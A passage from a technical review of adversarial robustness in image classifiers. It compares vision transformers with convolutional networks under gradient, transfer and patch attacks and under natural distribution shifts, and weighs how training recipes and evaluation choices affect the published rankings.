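Results under FGSM were very different. On CIFAR-10, BiT-M-R101x3, a 101-layer BiT of triple width, kept 85.2% accuracy, compared with 56.3% for ViT-L/16 and 23.0% for ResNet-56. Under PGD at the same radius, BiT-M-R101x3 had 0% accuracy.

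FGSM covers the full 8 levels in one step. If the loss surface is curved over that distance, the step can land on an image that the network still labels correctly, even though adversarial examples exist nearby. PGD's smaller steps can follow the curve.

The FGSM results alone would also have overstated the robustness of larger models, which resisted FGSM's single, poorly aimed step better than smaller models but lost that entire advantage under PGD. On ImageNet, accuracy under FGSM rose from 23.1% for ViT-B/16 to 27.9% for ViT-L/16 at the same image size, from 11.8% for ResNet-50 to 18.1% for ResNet-152, and from 28.7% for the smallest BiT to 60.9% for the largest.

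### Carrying an attack from one network to another

Mahmood and colleagues then asked whether an adversarial example for one network also fools another. They took $m=1{,}000$ images that both networks classified correctly, computed an adversarial version $A_i(x)$ of each on network $i$, and counted how often network $j$ got it wrong:

$$t_{i\to j}=\frac{1}{m}\sum_{k=1}^{m}\mathbf{1}\left[\,C_j\big(A_i(x_k)\big)\neq y_k\,\right]$$

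Here $C_j(x)$ is the label that network $j$ gives to $x$, and the bracket equals 1 when that label is wrong and 0 otherwise. For each pair, the reported rate is the highest from the FGSM, PGD and momentum attacks. The table gives some of the results. Its ImageNet column uses the 512-pixel ViT-L/16.

| Attack computed on | Tried on | CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-100 | ImageNet |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BiT-M-R50x1 | ViT-L/16 | 5.7% | 15.5% | 11.8% |
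| ViT-L/16 | BiT-M-R50x1 | 42.5% | 47.6% | 34.3% |
| ViT-B/16 | ViT-L/16 | 88.9% | 93.2% | 39.6% |
| Smaller ResNet | Larger ResNet | 87.2% | 68.9% | 86.7% |
| BiT-M-R50x1 | Larger BiT | 51.4% | 56.5% | 24.9% |
| BiT-M-R50x1 | Smaller ResNet | 7.0% | 4.9% | 24.7% |

Transfer from the CNN to the transformer is especially low. Shao and colleagues saw the same asymmetry with FGSM and attributed it to the CNNs' reliance on high-frequency patterns, which they expected to be specific to each network and so to transfer poorly. *Beyond Deceptive Flatness* (2025) still found that every method it tested did significantly worse from Inception-v3, a CNN, to ViT-B/16 than in the opposite direction.

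Differences other than attention also affect how often attacks carry over. BiT and ResNet are both convolutional, yet only 7.0% of attacks on CIFAR-10 carried over from BiT-M-R50x1 to ResNet-56, compared with 13.0% from ViT-L/16. Image size matters too. On ImageNet, attacks computed on the 224-pixel ViT-L/16 fooled ViT-B/16 90.9% of the time. Attacks computed on the 512-pixel version fooled ViT-B/16 28.0% of the time, about as often as they fooled ResNet-50 (28.4%). Shrinking the attacked image to fit the target presumably destroys much of the perturbation.

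### Mixing the two families as a defence

Because attacks transfer poorly between the two families, a simple defence might be to keep one ViT and one BiT and choose between them at random for each input. Suppose the attacker can fool the 512-pixel ViT-L/16 every time, and the same images fool BiT-M-R152x4 26.3% of the time. The expected success rate is then (100% + 26.3%)/2, or about 63%, so robust accuracy appears to rise from zero to 37% without reducing clean accuracy.

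The defence did help against black-box attackers. Mahmood and colleagues tested it with RayS, an attack that uses only the predicted label and up to 10,000 queries per image. For single networks, robust accuracy on CIFAR-10 was 14.5% with ViT-L/16 and 0.8% with ResNet-56, and on ImageNet it was 1.6% with ViT-B/16 and 3.1% with ResNet-50. The mixed pair raised robust accuracy by 66.5 percentage points on CIFAR-10, 73 on CIFAR-100 and 32.1 on ImageNet. Some of that gain probably comes from the random choice itself, because RayS compares labels across queries, and a defence that switches networks between queries can return different labels for the same image.

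They also tried a transfer attack on CIFAR-10 in which the attacker had all the training images, labelled them by querying the defence, and trained a ViT-B/32 surrogate on them. The pair kept 57% accuracy, 26.2 points better than a single network. However, the attacker used only one surrogate, from one of the two families. An attacker without the weights could train a surrogate from each family and attack both together, much as later attackers of commercial models combined many surrogates.

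An attacker who has both networks' weights can attack them directly. Mahmood and colleagues built an attack that adds the two networks' gradients at every step, weighting the transformer's gradient by its attention. It fooled the pair 74.0% of the time on CIFAR-10 and 84.4% on CIFAR-100. They report 91.8% for ImageNet, although their detailed results imply 87.3%.

The 37% estimate was wrong because it accounted only for perturbations designed for one network. A low transfer rate means that such a perturbation seldom fools the other network. But each network has many adversarial examples within the allowed radius, and the attacker needs only one that fools both. Finding it required careful weighting of the two networks' gradients. With equal weights on CIFAR-10, the attack reduced BiT to 0.1% accuracy but left the ViT at 94.9%, because BiT's gradient dominated the sum. With better-chosen weights,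 both networks fell to about 26%.

### Weak features or weak attacks

The transfer rates themselves depended heavily on the attack. From ViT-L/16 to BiT-M-R50x1 on CIFAR-10, PGD succeeded 17.9% of the time and momentum 42.5%. Momentum replaces the current gradient with a running total,

$$g_{t+1}=\mu\,g_t+\frac{\nabla_x L(\theta,x^{t},y)}{\left\|\nabla_x L(\theta,x^{t},y)\right\|_1},$$

and steps in the direction of its sign. The factor $\mu$ sets how much of the past to keep, and dividing by the $\ell_1$ length (the sum of absolute values) stops any single step from dominating. Plain PGD tends to exploit quirks of the surrogate that other networks lack. Directions that persist over several steps are more likely to work elsewhere.

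Naseer, Ranasinghe and colleagues (2021), in *On Improving Adversarial Transferability of Vision Transformers*, asked whether attacks made on transformers transfer poorly to other models because the transformers' features are weak or because the attack is weak. An ordinary attack uses only the last block's class token. The group instead passed the class token from every block through the network's final classifier and attacked all the resulting predictions at once. The early blocks' tokens were nearly useless for classification, so the group also added a small module after each block and trained these modules for one epoch with the original weights frozen, a step they call token refinement.

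Other methods change how the attacker computes the gradient. A transformer's attention output is $\sum_j A_{ij}v_j$, so a small change in the input affects it in two ways:

$$d\,\text{out}_i=\sum_j A_{ij}\,dv_j+\sum_j dA_{ij}\,v_j$$

In *Towards Transferable Adversarial Attacks on Vision Transformers*, Wei, Chen and colleagues (2021) dropped the second sum, treated the attention weights as constants, and updated only a random 130 of the 196 patches at each step. In *Transferable Adversarial Attacks on Vision Transformers with Token Gradient Regularization*, Zhang, Huang and colleagues (2023) removed the most extreme token gradients inside each block and scaled down the rest. Both methods deliberately discard part of the correct gradient because that part tends to be specific to the surrogate.

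Wu, Tan and colleagues (2025), in *Boosting Generative Adversarial Transferability with Self-supervised Vision Transformer Features*, developed an attack that uses no class labels. Their surrogates were two ViTs trained on images alone: DINO, which learns to match different views of an image, and MAE, which learns to fill in hidden patches. They trained a separate generator network to produce perturbations that push both ViTs' internal features away from those of the original image.

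The table shows success rates against CNNs before and after each change. The radius is 16/255, except in the last row, where it is 10/255.

| Method | Surrogate and target | Before | After |
|---|---|---|---|
| Naseer and colleagues, added to PGD | DeiT-B to a BiT ResNet-50 | 18.7% | 37.9% |
| Naseer and colleagues, added to momentum | DeiT-B to a BiT ResNet-50 | 37.0% | 61.6% |
| Naseer and colleagues, added to momentum with random resizing | DeiT-B to a BiT ResNet-50 | 56.2% | 80.1% |
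| Wei and colleagues, added to momentum | ViT-B/16 to four CNNs | 35.6% | 48.8% |
| Zhang and colleagues, compared with momentum | ViT-B/16 to four CNNs | 29.0% | 42.7% |
| Zhang and colleagues, compared with momentum | PiT-B to Inception-v3 | 36.3% | 72.1% |
| Wu and colleagues, compared with momentum on a supervised ViT-B/16 | DINO and MAE to ResNet-50 | 32.3% | 81.7% |

These gains show that the first measurements greatly understated what an attacker could do. In Naseer and colleagues' tests, attacks using ordinary momentum succeeded against ResNet-152 about equally often whether the surrogate was the 5-million-parameter DeiT or the 86-million-parameter one (45.6% and 44.7%). With the new method, the rates rose to 54.0% and 70.2%, because it exploited the larger network's richer features, which the earlier attack had not.

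Only part of the improvement comes from knowledge of transformers. Random resizing and padding, a technique from attacks on CNNs, raised the momentum attack's success rate from 37.0% to 56.2% by itself. Naseer and colleagues' refinement modules contain convolutions and learn from the ImageNet training set, so they may make the surrogate somewhat more like a CNN. Attacking every block without these modules still raised the rate from 56.2% to 73.0%.

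Wu and colleagues change both the surrogate and the kind of attack in their comparison with momentum. An older generator attack, CDA, fooled ResNet-50 74.3% of the time using an ordinary supervised ViT-B/16, so self-supervised features account for only a small part of the jump to 81.7%. Another generator attack, BIA, reached only 21.8% with the same supervised ViT, so the choice of attack changed the transfer rate by more than 50 points for this pair of networks.

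### The gap that remains

The surrogate affects transfer even when the attack stays the same, so Naseer and colleagues' abstract goes too far in blaming the low transfer entirely on poor attack procedures. In Wu and colleagues' tests, CDA fooled PiT-B, a transformer with pooling layers, 59.7% of the time with ViT-B/16 as the surrogate but only 5.9% of the time with ResNet-152. Zhang and colleagues' method, also using ViT-B/16, fooled seven other transformers 69.8% of the time on average, compared with 42.7% for CNNs. *Boosting Adversarial Transferability via Commonality-Oriented Gradient Optimization* (2025) attributes such drops to an "intrinsic gap" between the two architectures.

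But attacks do not always transfer better within a model family than between families. When Zhang and colleagues used PiT-B, a transformer, as the surrogate, the attacks fooled all four CNNs more often (64.8% to 72.1%) than ViT-B/16 (60.3%), which is also a transformer. Wei and colleagues concluded that the features and biases of the two families are "not as different as one might suspect".

Attacks computed on CNNs have also become better at fooling transformers. Wang, Ge and colleagues (2026), in *Devling into Adversarial Transferability on Image Classification*, ran many published attacks under the same conditions, with ResNet-50 as the surrogate and a radius of 16/255. The basic iterative attack fooled a ViT 7.5% of the time, and the momentum attack 14.5%. Variance tuning, which corrects each gradient using gradients at nearby points, reached 31.9%. A newer attack called GRA reached 46.3%,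 higher than the basic attack's 36.5% against VGG-16, which is also a CNN. But GRA fooled VGG-16 84.6% of the time, so the ViT was still much harder to attack. *NAT* (2025) reports a similar gap. An attack computed on VGG-16 fooled CNNs 84.0% of the time and transformers 25.0%. Allowing 40 queries instead of one raised the rate for transformers to 53.5%.

Training may explain part of what looks like an effect of architecture. In an experiment by Mahmood and colleagues, sharing the target's pretraining helped the attacker far more than sharing its architecture. The target was a ViT-L/16 pretrained on ImageNet-21k, and the attacker had a tenth of the CIFAR-10 training data. The target kept 92.4% accuracy when the attacker used a ViT-B/32 surrogate without pretraining, and 84.4% when the surrogate was a VGG-16. When the ViT-B/32 was also pretrained on ImageNet-21k, the target's accuracy fell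 to 53.0%.

*Why Does Little Robustness Help?* (2023) found that the surrogate's training recipe also affects transfer. Training with mixed images or softened labels made the surrogate's gradients less like those of ordinary networks, while sharpness-aware minimisation made them more alike and improved transfer. DeiT may be a poor surrogate partly because its recipe relies on heavy augmentation. *Defense That Attacks* (2025) found that adversarially training the surrogate also strengthens transfer between CNNs and ViTs in both directions.

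The target model's size also makes some difference. In Naseer and colleagues' tests, a momentum attack computed on VGG-19 fooled ViT-L 12.8% of the time and the smaller ViT-S 28.4%. Their strongest attack computed on DeiT-B raised those rates to 78.9% and 95.3%. The gap between the two models stayed at about 16 points, but ViT-L now classified only about one in five attacked images correctly.

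## Training a transformer and a convolutional network the same way

To separate the effects of training and design, Bai, Mei and colleagues (2021), in *Are Transformers More Robust Than CNNs?*, trained a vision transformer and a convolutional network (CNN) from scratch. The transformer, DeiT-S, has about 22 million parameters, and the CNN, ResNet-50, has about 25 million. The researchers trained both on ImageNet alone for 100 epochs, or passes through the data. The two networks were almost equally accurate on unaltered images, at 76.8% for the transformer and 76.9% for the CNN.

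Under AutoAttack at a radius of 0.001, DeiT-S kept 22.1% accuracy and ResNet-50 kept 17.8%. At a radius of 4/255, both fell to 0%. The test used all 50,000 validation images, so the 4.3-point lead at the smaller radius is far too large to come from the choice of images. The lead is also far smaller than the 34.9-point gap that Shao and colleagues measured between ViT-S/16 and ResNet50-32x4d.

The two networks match in size, data, training length and clean accuracy, but not in optimiser or augmentation. ResNet-50 had the usual CNN recipe, which is stochastic gradient descent (SGD) with momentum and no regularisation except weight decay. DeiT-S had AdamW, an optimiser that adapts the step size for each weight, and three kinds of data augmentation. RandAugment applies random edits to an image, MixUp blends two images and their labels, and CutMix pastes a rectangle from one image onto another.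 Without these augmentations, DeiT-S overfits and loses a lot of accuracy. Either difference could explain the remaining 4.3 points, and Bai and colleagues report no AutoAttack result at 0.001 for a ResNet-50 trained with DeiT's augmentation.

### The same pair after adversarial training

Ordinary training left no robustness to compare at 4/255, so Bai and colleagues trained both networks adversarially at that radius, using a single attack step per image. This worked for ResNet-50, but DeiT-S ended up with only about 4% accuracy under five-step PGD. They thought that heavy augmentation and an attack together made the training images too hard to learn from. When they increased the augmentation gradually over the first ten epochs, DeiT-S reached about 44%.

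| Network | Activation | Clean accuracy | 100-step PGD | AutoAttack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 | ReLU | 66.77% | 32.26% | 26.41% |
| ResNet-50 | GELU | 67.38% | 40.27% | 35.51% |
| DeiT-S | GELU | 66.50% | 40.32% | 35.50% |

With its standard ReLU activation, ResNet-50 was nine points behind DeiT-S under AutoAttack. Bai and colleagues then tried the transformer's training methods and activation function on it, one at a time. AdamW made its adversarial training collapse, and strong augmentation made the training unstable. Replacing ReLU with GELU, the activation that transformers use, reduced the gap to 0.01 points, or five images out of 50,000.

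An activation is a simple function that a network applies to each intermediate value between its layers. The two in question are

$$\text{ReLU}(z)=\max(0,z),\qquad \text{GELU}(z)=z\,\Phi(z),$$

where $\Phi$ is the normal distribution function. Their curves look similar, but their slopes differ near zero. The slope of ReLU is 0 at $z=-0.01$ and 1 at $z=0.01$, while the slope of GELU only changes from 0.49 to 0.51.

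The slopes matter because adversarial training relies on the gradient with respect to the image. For a small network $f(x)=\sum_k a_k\,\sigma(w_k\cdot x+b_k)$ with activation $\sigma$, that gradient is

$$\nabla_x f=\sum_k a_k\,\sigma'(w_k\cdot x+b_k)\,w_k .$$

With ReLU, $\sigma'$ is either 0 or 1, so each term is either fully present or absent. If a tiny change to the image pushes one unit's input across zero, a whole term appears or disappears. In a network with many thousands of units, the gradient at the original image can then be a poor guide to the loss a few pixel levels away. A one-step attack uses only that gradient, so it produces weaker training examples. Optimisation is also harder, because small changes to the weights can abruptly change both the attack and the gradients used for learning. With GELU, the terms change gradually. Bai and colleagues took the idea of using a smooth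 activation from Xie and colleagues, who had found that smooth activations strengthen adversarial training.

GELU's improvement is unlikely to come from masked gradients. It raised ResNet-50's accuracy by 8.0 points under PGD and 9.1 under AutoAttack, whereas masking would normally produce a smaller gain under AutoAttack, the stronger test. The improvement also seems specific to adversarial training. When Liu and colleagues replaced ReLU with GELU while developing ConvNeXt with ordinary training, clean accuracy stayed at 80.6%.

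Bai and colleagues describe the result as a CNN adopting the transformer's training recipe. This is a loose description because an activation function is part of a network's design, and the improved ResNet-50 still used the CNN optimiser, without the heavy augmentation. The experiment shows that a network can reach 35.5% at 4/255 without self-attention, but it doesn't explain the 4.3-point lead at 0.001, which was between networks that had no adversarial training.

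The training recipe mattered just as much for the transformer. When Bai and colleagues adversarially trained DeiT-S with SGD and without strong augmentation, its accuracy under 100-step PGD fell from 40.3% to 31.9%, about the same as that of the ReLU version of ResNet-50. Its clean accuracy fell to 59.9%.

### Texture patches and CutMix

Bai and colleagues also tested patch attacks on networks without adversarial training. Their Texture Patch Attack is a black-box method that pastes textures from a prepared dictionary onto the image and searches for the most harmful choice. It could use four patches covering up to 10% of the image. DeiT-S kept 47.7% accuracy and ResNet-50 kept 19.7%, a much larger gap than under AutoAttack.

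They suspected augmentation, and CutMix in particular, because it teaches a network to cope with foreign material in part of an image. CutMix combines two training images $x_A$ and $x_B$ with labels $y_A$ and $y_B$:

$$\tilde{x}=M\odot x_A+(1-M)\odot x_B,\qquad \tilde{y}=\lambda y_A+(1-\lambda)y_B$$

The mask $M$ is 0 inside a random rectangle and 1 elsewhere, and $\lambda$ is the share of the image that comes from $x_A$. The network has to recognise the first image from the part that remains visible, much as it must when an attacker covers part of a picture. Bai and colleagues tested this idea by retraining ResNet-50 with different combinations of augmentations.

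| Network | Augmentation | Clean accuracy | Accuracy under texture patches |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 | None of the three | 76.9% | 19.7% |
| ResNet-50 | RandAugment | 77.5% | 24.3% |
| ResNet-50 | MixUp | 75.9% | 31.5% |
| ResNet-50 | CutMix | 77.2% | 49.1% |
| ResNet-50 | CutMix and MixUp | 77.1% | 39.8% |
| ResNet-50 | CutMix and RandAugment | 76.7% | 52.4% |
| ResNet-50 | All three | 76.4% | 48.6% |
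| DeiT-S | All three | 76.8% | 47.7% |

CutMix alone raised ResNet-50's accuracy by 29.4 points, more than the original 28-point gap. The last two rows are the fairest comparison because both networks have the same augmentation, and their accuracies differ by less than a point. The 52.4% result is weak evidence that the CNN is better, because it is the best of several ResNet-50 recipes and Bai and colleagues did not try the same recipes on DeiT-S. With ten patches instead of four, the best ResNet-50 kept 34.5% accuracy and DeiT-S kept 28.9%.

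The transformer's apparent advantage against this attack came from its training data. The attack does not use gradients or target self-attention, so the result provides little evidence about patches designed to mislead attention.

### What a fair comparison holds fixed

A shared recipe can be unfair, which is why Shao and colleagues had used separately tuned networks. Pinto, Torr and Dokania (2022) raised this objection to Bai and colleagues' work in *An Impartial Take to the CNN vs Transformer Robustness Contest*. The standard DeiT recipe lasts 300 epochs and includes further regularisation, and cutting it to 100 epochs leaves the transformer well below its best. Pinto and colleagues preferred to compare each network as its designers trained it, since that is what a practitioner would use.

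The 100-epoch schedule did lower the transformer's clean accuracy more than the CNN's. When Bai and colleagues trained for 300 epochs instead, DeiT-S reached 79.9%, a gain of 3.1 points, and ResNet-50 reached 78.1%, a gain of 1.2. The short schedule may also have reduced the transformer's lead under attack. In Shao and colleagues' tests, the public DeiT of the same size kept 30.2% accuracy under AutoAttack at a radius of 0.001, eight points more than the version trained for 100 epochs. Bai and colleagues did not attack their 300-epoch networks, so their results don't rule this out. But separate tuning doesn't help at larger radii, since Shao and colleagues' tuned networks had also lost practically all their accuracy at 0.01.

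Pinto and colleagues also object to matching networks by parameter count. ViT-L/32 and ViT-L/16 both have a little over 300 million parameters, but ViT-L/16 uses smaller patches, so it processes four times as many and needs about 61 billion operations per image instead of 15 billion. The objection matters less for Bai and colleagues' pair, because DeiT-S needs 4.6 billion operations and ResNet-50 needs 4.1 billion, according to Liu and colleagues, and the two had nearly equal clean accuracy.

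Part of the disagreement comes from asking different questions. Comparing the best available versions is useful for choosing a network to download, but testing whether self-attention causes robustness requires varying the architecture while keeping everything else the same. This is not fully possible, because AdamW breaks the adversarial training of ResNet-50 and SGD weakens DeiT-S. It is more convincing to train each network with several recipes and check whether the ranking changes. Bai and colleagues varied the CNN's recipe and found that the ranking changed on texture patches but not on natural shifts.

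### The RobustART benchmark

A much larger comparison seems to contradict Bai and colleagues. Tang, Gong and colleagues (*Robust ART*, 2021) trained 49 architectures under what they call aligned settings and concluded that transformers are more robust to adversarial noise than CNNs. They trained every network for 100 epochs with light augmentation (random crops, flips and colour changes) and slightly softened labels. But they used SGD for CNNs and AdamW for transformers, because SGD fails to train the transformers properly.

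They used nine attacks: FGSM, AutoAttack, PGD with momentum, a transfer attack, the $\ell_2$ attacks Carlini–Wagner and DDN, and three versions of PGD, each for a different norm. The $\ell_\infty$ radii were 0.5/255, 2/255 and 8/255. Their main score, worst-case attack robustness, is the share of images on which the network withstands all nine attacks at a given strength. It leaves out images that the network got wrong before any attack, so it is higher than robust accuracy as defined earlier.

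| Network | Training | Clean accuracy | Worst case at 0.5/255 | Worst case at 2/255 | Worst case at 8/255 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ViT-B/16 | Aligned settings | 66.7% | 22.3% | 0.06% | 0% |
| ViT-B/16 | Standard transformer recipe | 75.1% | 18.7% | 0.04% | 0% |
| Mixer-B/16 | Aligned settings | 62.6% | 19.9% | 0.10% | 0% |

At the smallest radius, half a pixel level or about 0.002, the transformers do have an advantage. WRN-101-2, a widened 101-layer ResNet, scored 9.6%. ViT-B/16 scored 22.3%, but on a smaller share of the images because its clean accuracy was lower. Multiplying that score by its clean accuracy gives ViT-B/16 a robust accuracy of 14.8% over all images. The ResNet's robust accuracy could not exceed 9.6% even if it had classified every unaltered image correctly, so the scoring method does not explain the transformer's lead.

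The advantage disappears at a perturbation size of 2/255. ViT-B/16's score of 0.06% means it withstood all nine attacks on only about 20 of the 33,000 images it had classified correctly. Under PGD alone, DeiT did better than ResNeXt, a CNN related to ResNet, at 0.5/255 but worse at 2/255.

These results are compatible with those of Bai and colleagues, whose ordinarily trained DeiT-S also led at a radius of 0.001 and lost all its accuracy at 4/255. The two studies appear to conflict because Tang and colleagues ranked the networks after ordinary training, whereas Bai and colleagues found equal scores after adversarial training and a change of activation function. The size of the transformer's lead at tiny radii does differ between the studies, but they used different networks, attacks and augmentation.

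The Mixer result also makes self-attention a less likely cause of the lead. An MLP-Mixer cuts an image into patches as a ViT does, but exchanges information between them through small fully connected networks with fixed weights instead of attention. Mixer-B/16 came within 2.4 points of ViT-B/16 at the smallest radius. Swin, which uses attention only within local windows, behaved more like the CNNs. Both results fit Benz and colleagues' suggestion that the CNNs' weakness comes from convolution, or from local processing more generally.

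Tang and colleagues also changed one training technique at a time. Augmentation usually lowered worst-case robustness. The standard transformer recipe, which uses much more augmentation, reduced ViT-B/16's score at 0.5/255 from 22.3% to 18.7%. Robust accuracy over all images barely changed (14.8% to 14.0%), because the network trained with that recipe classified more images correctly before the attack. AdamW made ordinary CNNs such as ResNet-50 less robust than SGD did in most tests. A recipe that helps one type of network can therefore harm the other, as Pinto and colleagues argued.

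Larger networks were more robust within most families, but not among small networks designed for phones. Resistance to $\ell_\infty$ attacks also fell with network size among EfficientNets, a family of CNNs whose larger versions take larger images. Tang and colleagues suspected that image size was the cause, and found a similar decline in other CNNs when they increased image size separately. Pretraining on ImageNet-21k lowered the worst-case score of both ResNet-50 and ViT-B/16.

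### The lead that survived

Bai and colleagues found that the transformer had a more durable advantage on images that no attacker had optimised. ImageNet-A contains real photographs chosen because a ResNet-50 misclassified them. ImageNet-C applies 15 kinds of corruption, such as blur, noise and fog, at five strengths. Stylized-ImageNet replaces the texture of each image but keeps its overall shapes. In the table below, the ImageNet-C column shows error, so lower is better, and the other columns show accuracy.

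| Network | Training | Clean | ImageNet-A | ImageNet-C error | Stylized-ImageNet |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 | CNN recipe | 76.9% | 3.2% | 57.9 | 8.3% |
| ResNet-50 | Full DeiT-S recipe | 76.3% | 4.5% | 55.6 | 8.2% |
| ResNet-50 | Best recipe found | 75.7% | 6.3% | 52.3 | 10.8% |
| DeiT-S | DeiT-S recipe | 76.8% | 12.2% | 48.0 | 13.0% |
| ResNet-101 | 300 epochs | 80.2% | 17.6% | 45.8 | 11.9% |
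| DeiT-S | 300 epochs | 79.9% | 19.2% | 42.8 | 15.1% |

This time, training both networks with the same recipe did not remove the gap. The best ResNet-50 recipe, which used SGD with RandAugment and MixUp, closed about a third of it on ImageNet-A and a little over half on the other two datasets. DeiT-S also stayed ahead of the 45-million-parameter ResNet-101 after 300 epochs, although its lead on ImageNet-A was only 1.6 points.

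Two further experiments suggest that the transformer's advantage comes from its architecture. The first used distillation, in which a student network learns to reproduce a teacher's output probabilities. A ResNet-50 taught by DeiT-S reached only 5.2% on ImageNet-A, while a DeiT-S taught by ResNet-50 reached 10.9%, more than twice its teacher's score. The advantage therefore depended on the student's design rather than on what it was taught. In the second, Bai and colleagues fed the output of ResNet-18's convolutional blocks into a small DeiT. This hybrid beat ResNet-50 by 1.1 points on ImageNet-A and 2.5 points on Stylized-ImageNet, but did worse than the pure transformer.

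Tang and colleagues reached the opposite conclusion, that CNNs cope better with natural changes, but much of this seems to be due to the light augmentation in their aligned recipe. On ImageNet-C, scored so that higher is better, ViT-B/16 got 30.0 with light augmentation, compared with 41.4 for ResNet-50. The standard transformer recipe raised ViT-B/16 to 41.5. This only matches the CNN, so the two studies still disagree about whether the transformer does better. The disagreement may depend on the choice of transformer, since ViT-B/16 has about four times as many parameters as DeiT-S and overfits more easily.

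### ConvNeXt and natural changes

ResNet-50 dates from 2015 and differs from DeiT-S in much more than attention. ConvNeXt is a better test of whether attention is necessary, because it uses convolution but shares many other features with transformers. Pinto and colleagues compared it with ViT and Swin, using public networks pretrained on ImageNet-21k with their designers' own training recipes. Besides ImageNet-A, they tested the networks on ImageNet-R, which contains artworks and other renditions, and ImageNet-Sketch, which contains drawings.

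| Network | Clean | ImageNet-A | ImageNet-R | ImageNet-Sketch |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ConvNeXt-B | 85.5% | 52.6% | 62.5% | 48.6% |
| Swin-B | 84.7% | 49.7% | 59.6% | 45.1% |
| ViT-B/16 | 78.0% | 24.2% | 43.2% | 18.2% |
| ConvNeXt-L | 86.3% | 58.2% | 64.6% | 50.1% |
| Swin-L | 85.8% | 59.5% | 64.2% | 48.9% |
| ViT-L/16 | 84.4% | 47.1% | 61.5% | 46.0% |

ConvNeXt does at least as well as the transformers except on ImageNet-A, where Swin-L leads ConvNeXt-L by 1.3 points. Pretraining does not explain ConvNeXt's success, since ConvNeXt-B trained on ImageNet alone still scored 35.8% on ImageNet-A, compared with 34.4% for Swin-B. The comparison with ViT-B/16 is less informative because that network is much less accurate even on ordinary images. Pinto and colleagues left out DeiT because it does worse than Swin, so although ConvNeXt closes the gap between convolutional networks and transformers,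 their study does not repeat the exact comparison with DeiT-S.

Some of the earlier gap also came from the tests. ImageNet-A is biased against ResNets by construction, and its results depend on how the images are resized and cropped. The smallest BiT, a CNN, scored 11.0% with the standard preprocessing and 26.9% with the preprocessing recommended for it. ViT-B/16 scored 24.2% and 23.3% respectively, so changing the preprocessing was enough to put the CNN ahead, with no change to the weights.

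Pinto and colleagues also questioned the idea that attention leads a network to learn better features. They joined handwritten digits to small photographs so that either half revealed the answer. For example, a zero always appeared with a car and a one with a truck. After briefly training networks on these pairs, they replaced one half at random. Replacing the photographs hardly affected any network, but replacing the digits reduced every network's accuracy to roughly the 50% expected from guessing. Like the CNNs, the transformers had learned the digits, which were the easier cue, and ignored the photographs.

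*In Transformer We Trust?* (Mondal and Jagtap, 2026), a review of transformer reliability, accepts that unfair comparisons produced the early claims of adversarial robustness. It still describes transformers as more robust to natural changes and attributes this largely to self-attention's preference for shape over texture. Its main example is ImageNet-A, on which a ViT scored 28.1% and a comparable BiT scored 6.5%. ConvNeXt's results make the shape-preference explanation doubtful, and the BiT score may be sensitive to how the images were prepared.

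Pinto and colleagues ran no adversarial attacks, and good results on natural changes do not carry over to such attacks. In Shao and colleagues' AutoAttack tests at a radius of 0.001, ConvNeXt-S and Swin-S were both much less robust than the older ViT-S/16. Tang and colleagues found that pretraining ViT-B/16 on ImageNet-21k raised its accuracy on the natural images in ImageNet-A from 3.8% to 23.1% but made it easier to attack.

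## Adversarial patches aimed at the attention mechanism

Most of the comparisons so far used PGD or AutoAttack, which don't take self-attention into account. The texture patches against which CutMix training had removed the transformer's lead didn't either. Lovisotto and colleagues argued that such attacks make transformers look more robust than they are, because the gradient contains little information about how much the attention weights could change. They tested this idea with small patches, since a single attention layer can spread one token's influence across the whole image.

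### Why the gradient misses the attention weights

The product rule splits the change in an attention head's output into a part through the attention weights, $\sum_j dA_{ij}\,v_j$, and a part through the values, $\sum_j A_{ij}\,dv_j$. In trained ViT and DeiT models, Lovisotto and colleagues found that the part through the weights was typically about 20 times smaller than the part through the values. PGD uses only the sign of the total gradient, so a term that small seldom changes the direction of a step. The imbalance was milder near the output, with a ratio of about one to four in the last layer of ViT-B.

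The softmax explains much of this. Let $s_{ip}$ be the score, before the softmax, that query $i$ gives to the patch's token $p$. If only that score changes, the output of token $i$ changes at the rate

$$\frac{\partial\,\text{out}_i}{\partial s_{ip}}=A_{ip}\,(v_p-\text{out}_i).$$

This gradient is close to zero when the token receives almost no attention, because $A_{ip}$ is tiny, and when it receives nearly all the attention, because the output then nearly equals $v_p$. Suppose the patch's token has a weight of 0.001. Raising its score by 10 multiplies the exponential by about 22,000 and lifts the weight to about 0.96, whereas the gradient predicts an increase of only about 0.01. An attacker who follows the gradient from the starting point therefore has almost no indication that such a large effect is possible.

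Jain and Dutta (2024), in *Towards Understanding and Improving Adversarial Robustness of Vision Transformers*, described a more extreme version of the problem. In the last block of an ordinarily trained ViT-B/16, the gap between the largest and second-largest attention scores was in the hundreds for some images. Because 32-bit arithmetic rounds $e^{-104}$ to zero, all the other attention weights become exactly zero, and so does the gradient through those weights. This is the same gradient masking as in the earlier example of logits multiplied by 1,000, but it can happen inside every attention block.

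Their remedy is to shrink the scores while computing the attack. On an adversarially trained ViT-B/16, this reduced accuracy under 100-step PGD from 61.1% to 58.0% on CIFAR-10 and from 30.0% to 27.0% on CIFAR-100. Enlarging the scores tenfold made the network look more robust on CIFAR-10, with 66.8% accuracy. So masking inside attention is real, but correcting it lowered this network's accuracy by only about three points against perturbations spread over the whole image.

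### Drawing every query to one token

Lovisotto and colleagues avoided the softmax by attacking the scores themselves. For head $h$ in layer $l$, their loss is the average score that all $n$ queries give to the patch's token:

$$L^{hl}=\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}s^{hl}_{ip}$$

Without the factor $A_{ip}$, the gradient stays useful even when the token starts with almost no attention. The attack combines this loss over all heads and layers, giving more weight to those that respond most, and adds it to the usual cross-entropy. A variant counts only the query of the class token, the token a ViT uses to make its prediction.

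One token can capture the attention of all the others in some networks but not in all. To find out when this is possible, a single attention layer was simulated with random tokens. Each token component had mean $\mu$ and variance 1, and a token $x$ had the query $-wx$ and the key $wx$, so $w$ sets the size of the projection weights. The attacker could change each component of one token by at most ε, and succeeded if at least 95% of the queries gave that token a weight of 0.99 or more.

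A short calculation shows what matters. If the attacker subtracts ε from every component of the token, its score for query $i$ rises by

$$\Delta s_i=\frac{w^2\varepsilon}{\sqrt d}\sum_{c=1}^{d}x_{ic}\;\approx\;w^2\,\varepsilon\,\mu\,\sqrt d .$$

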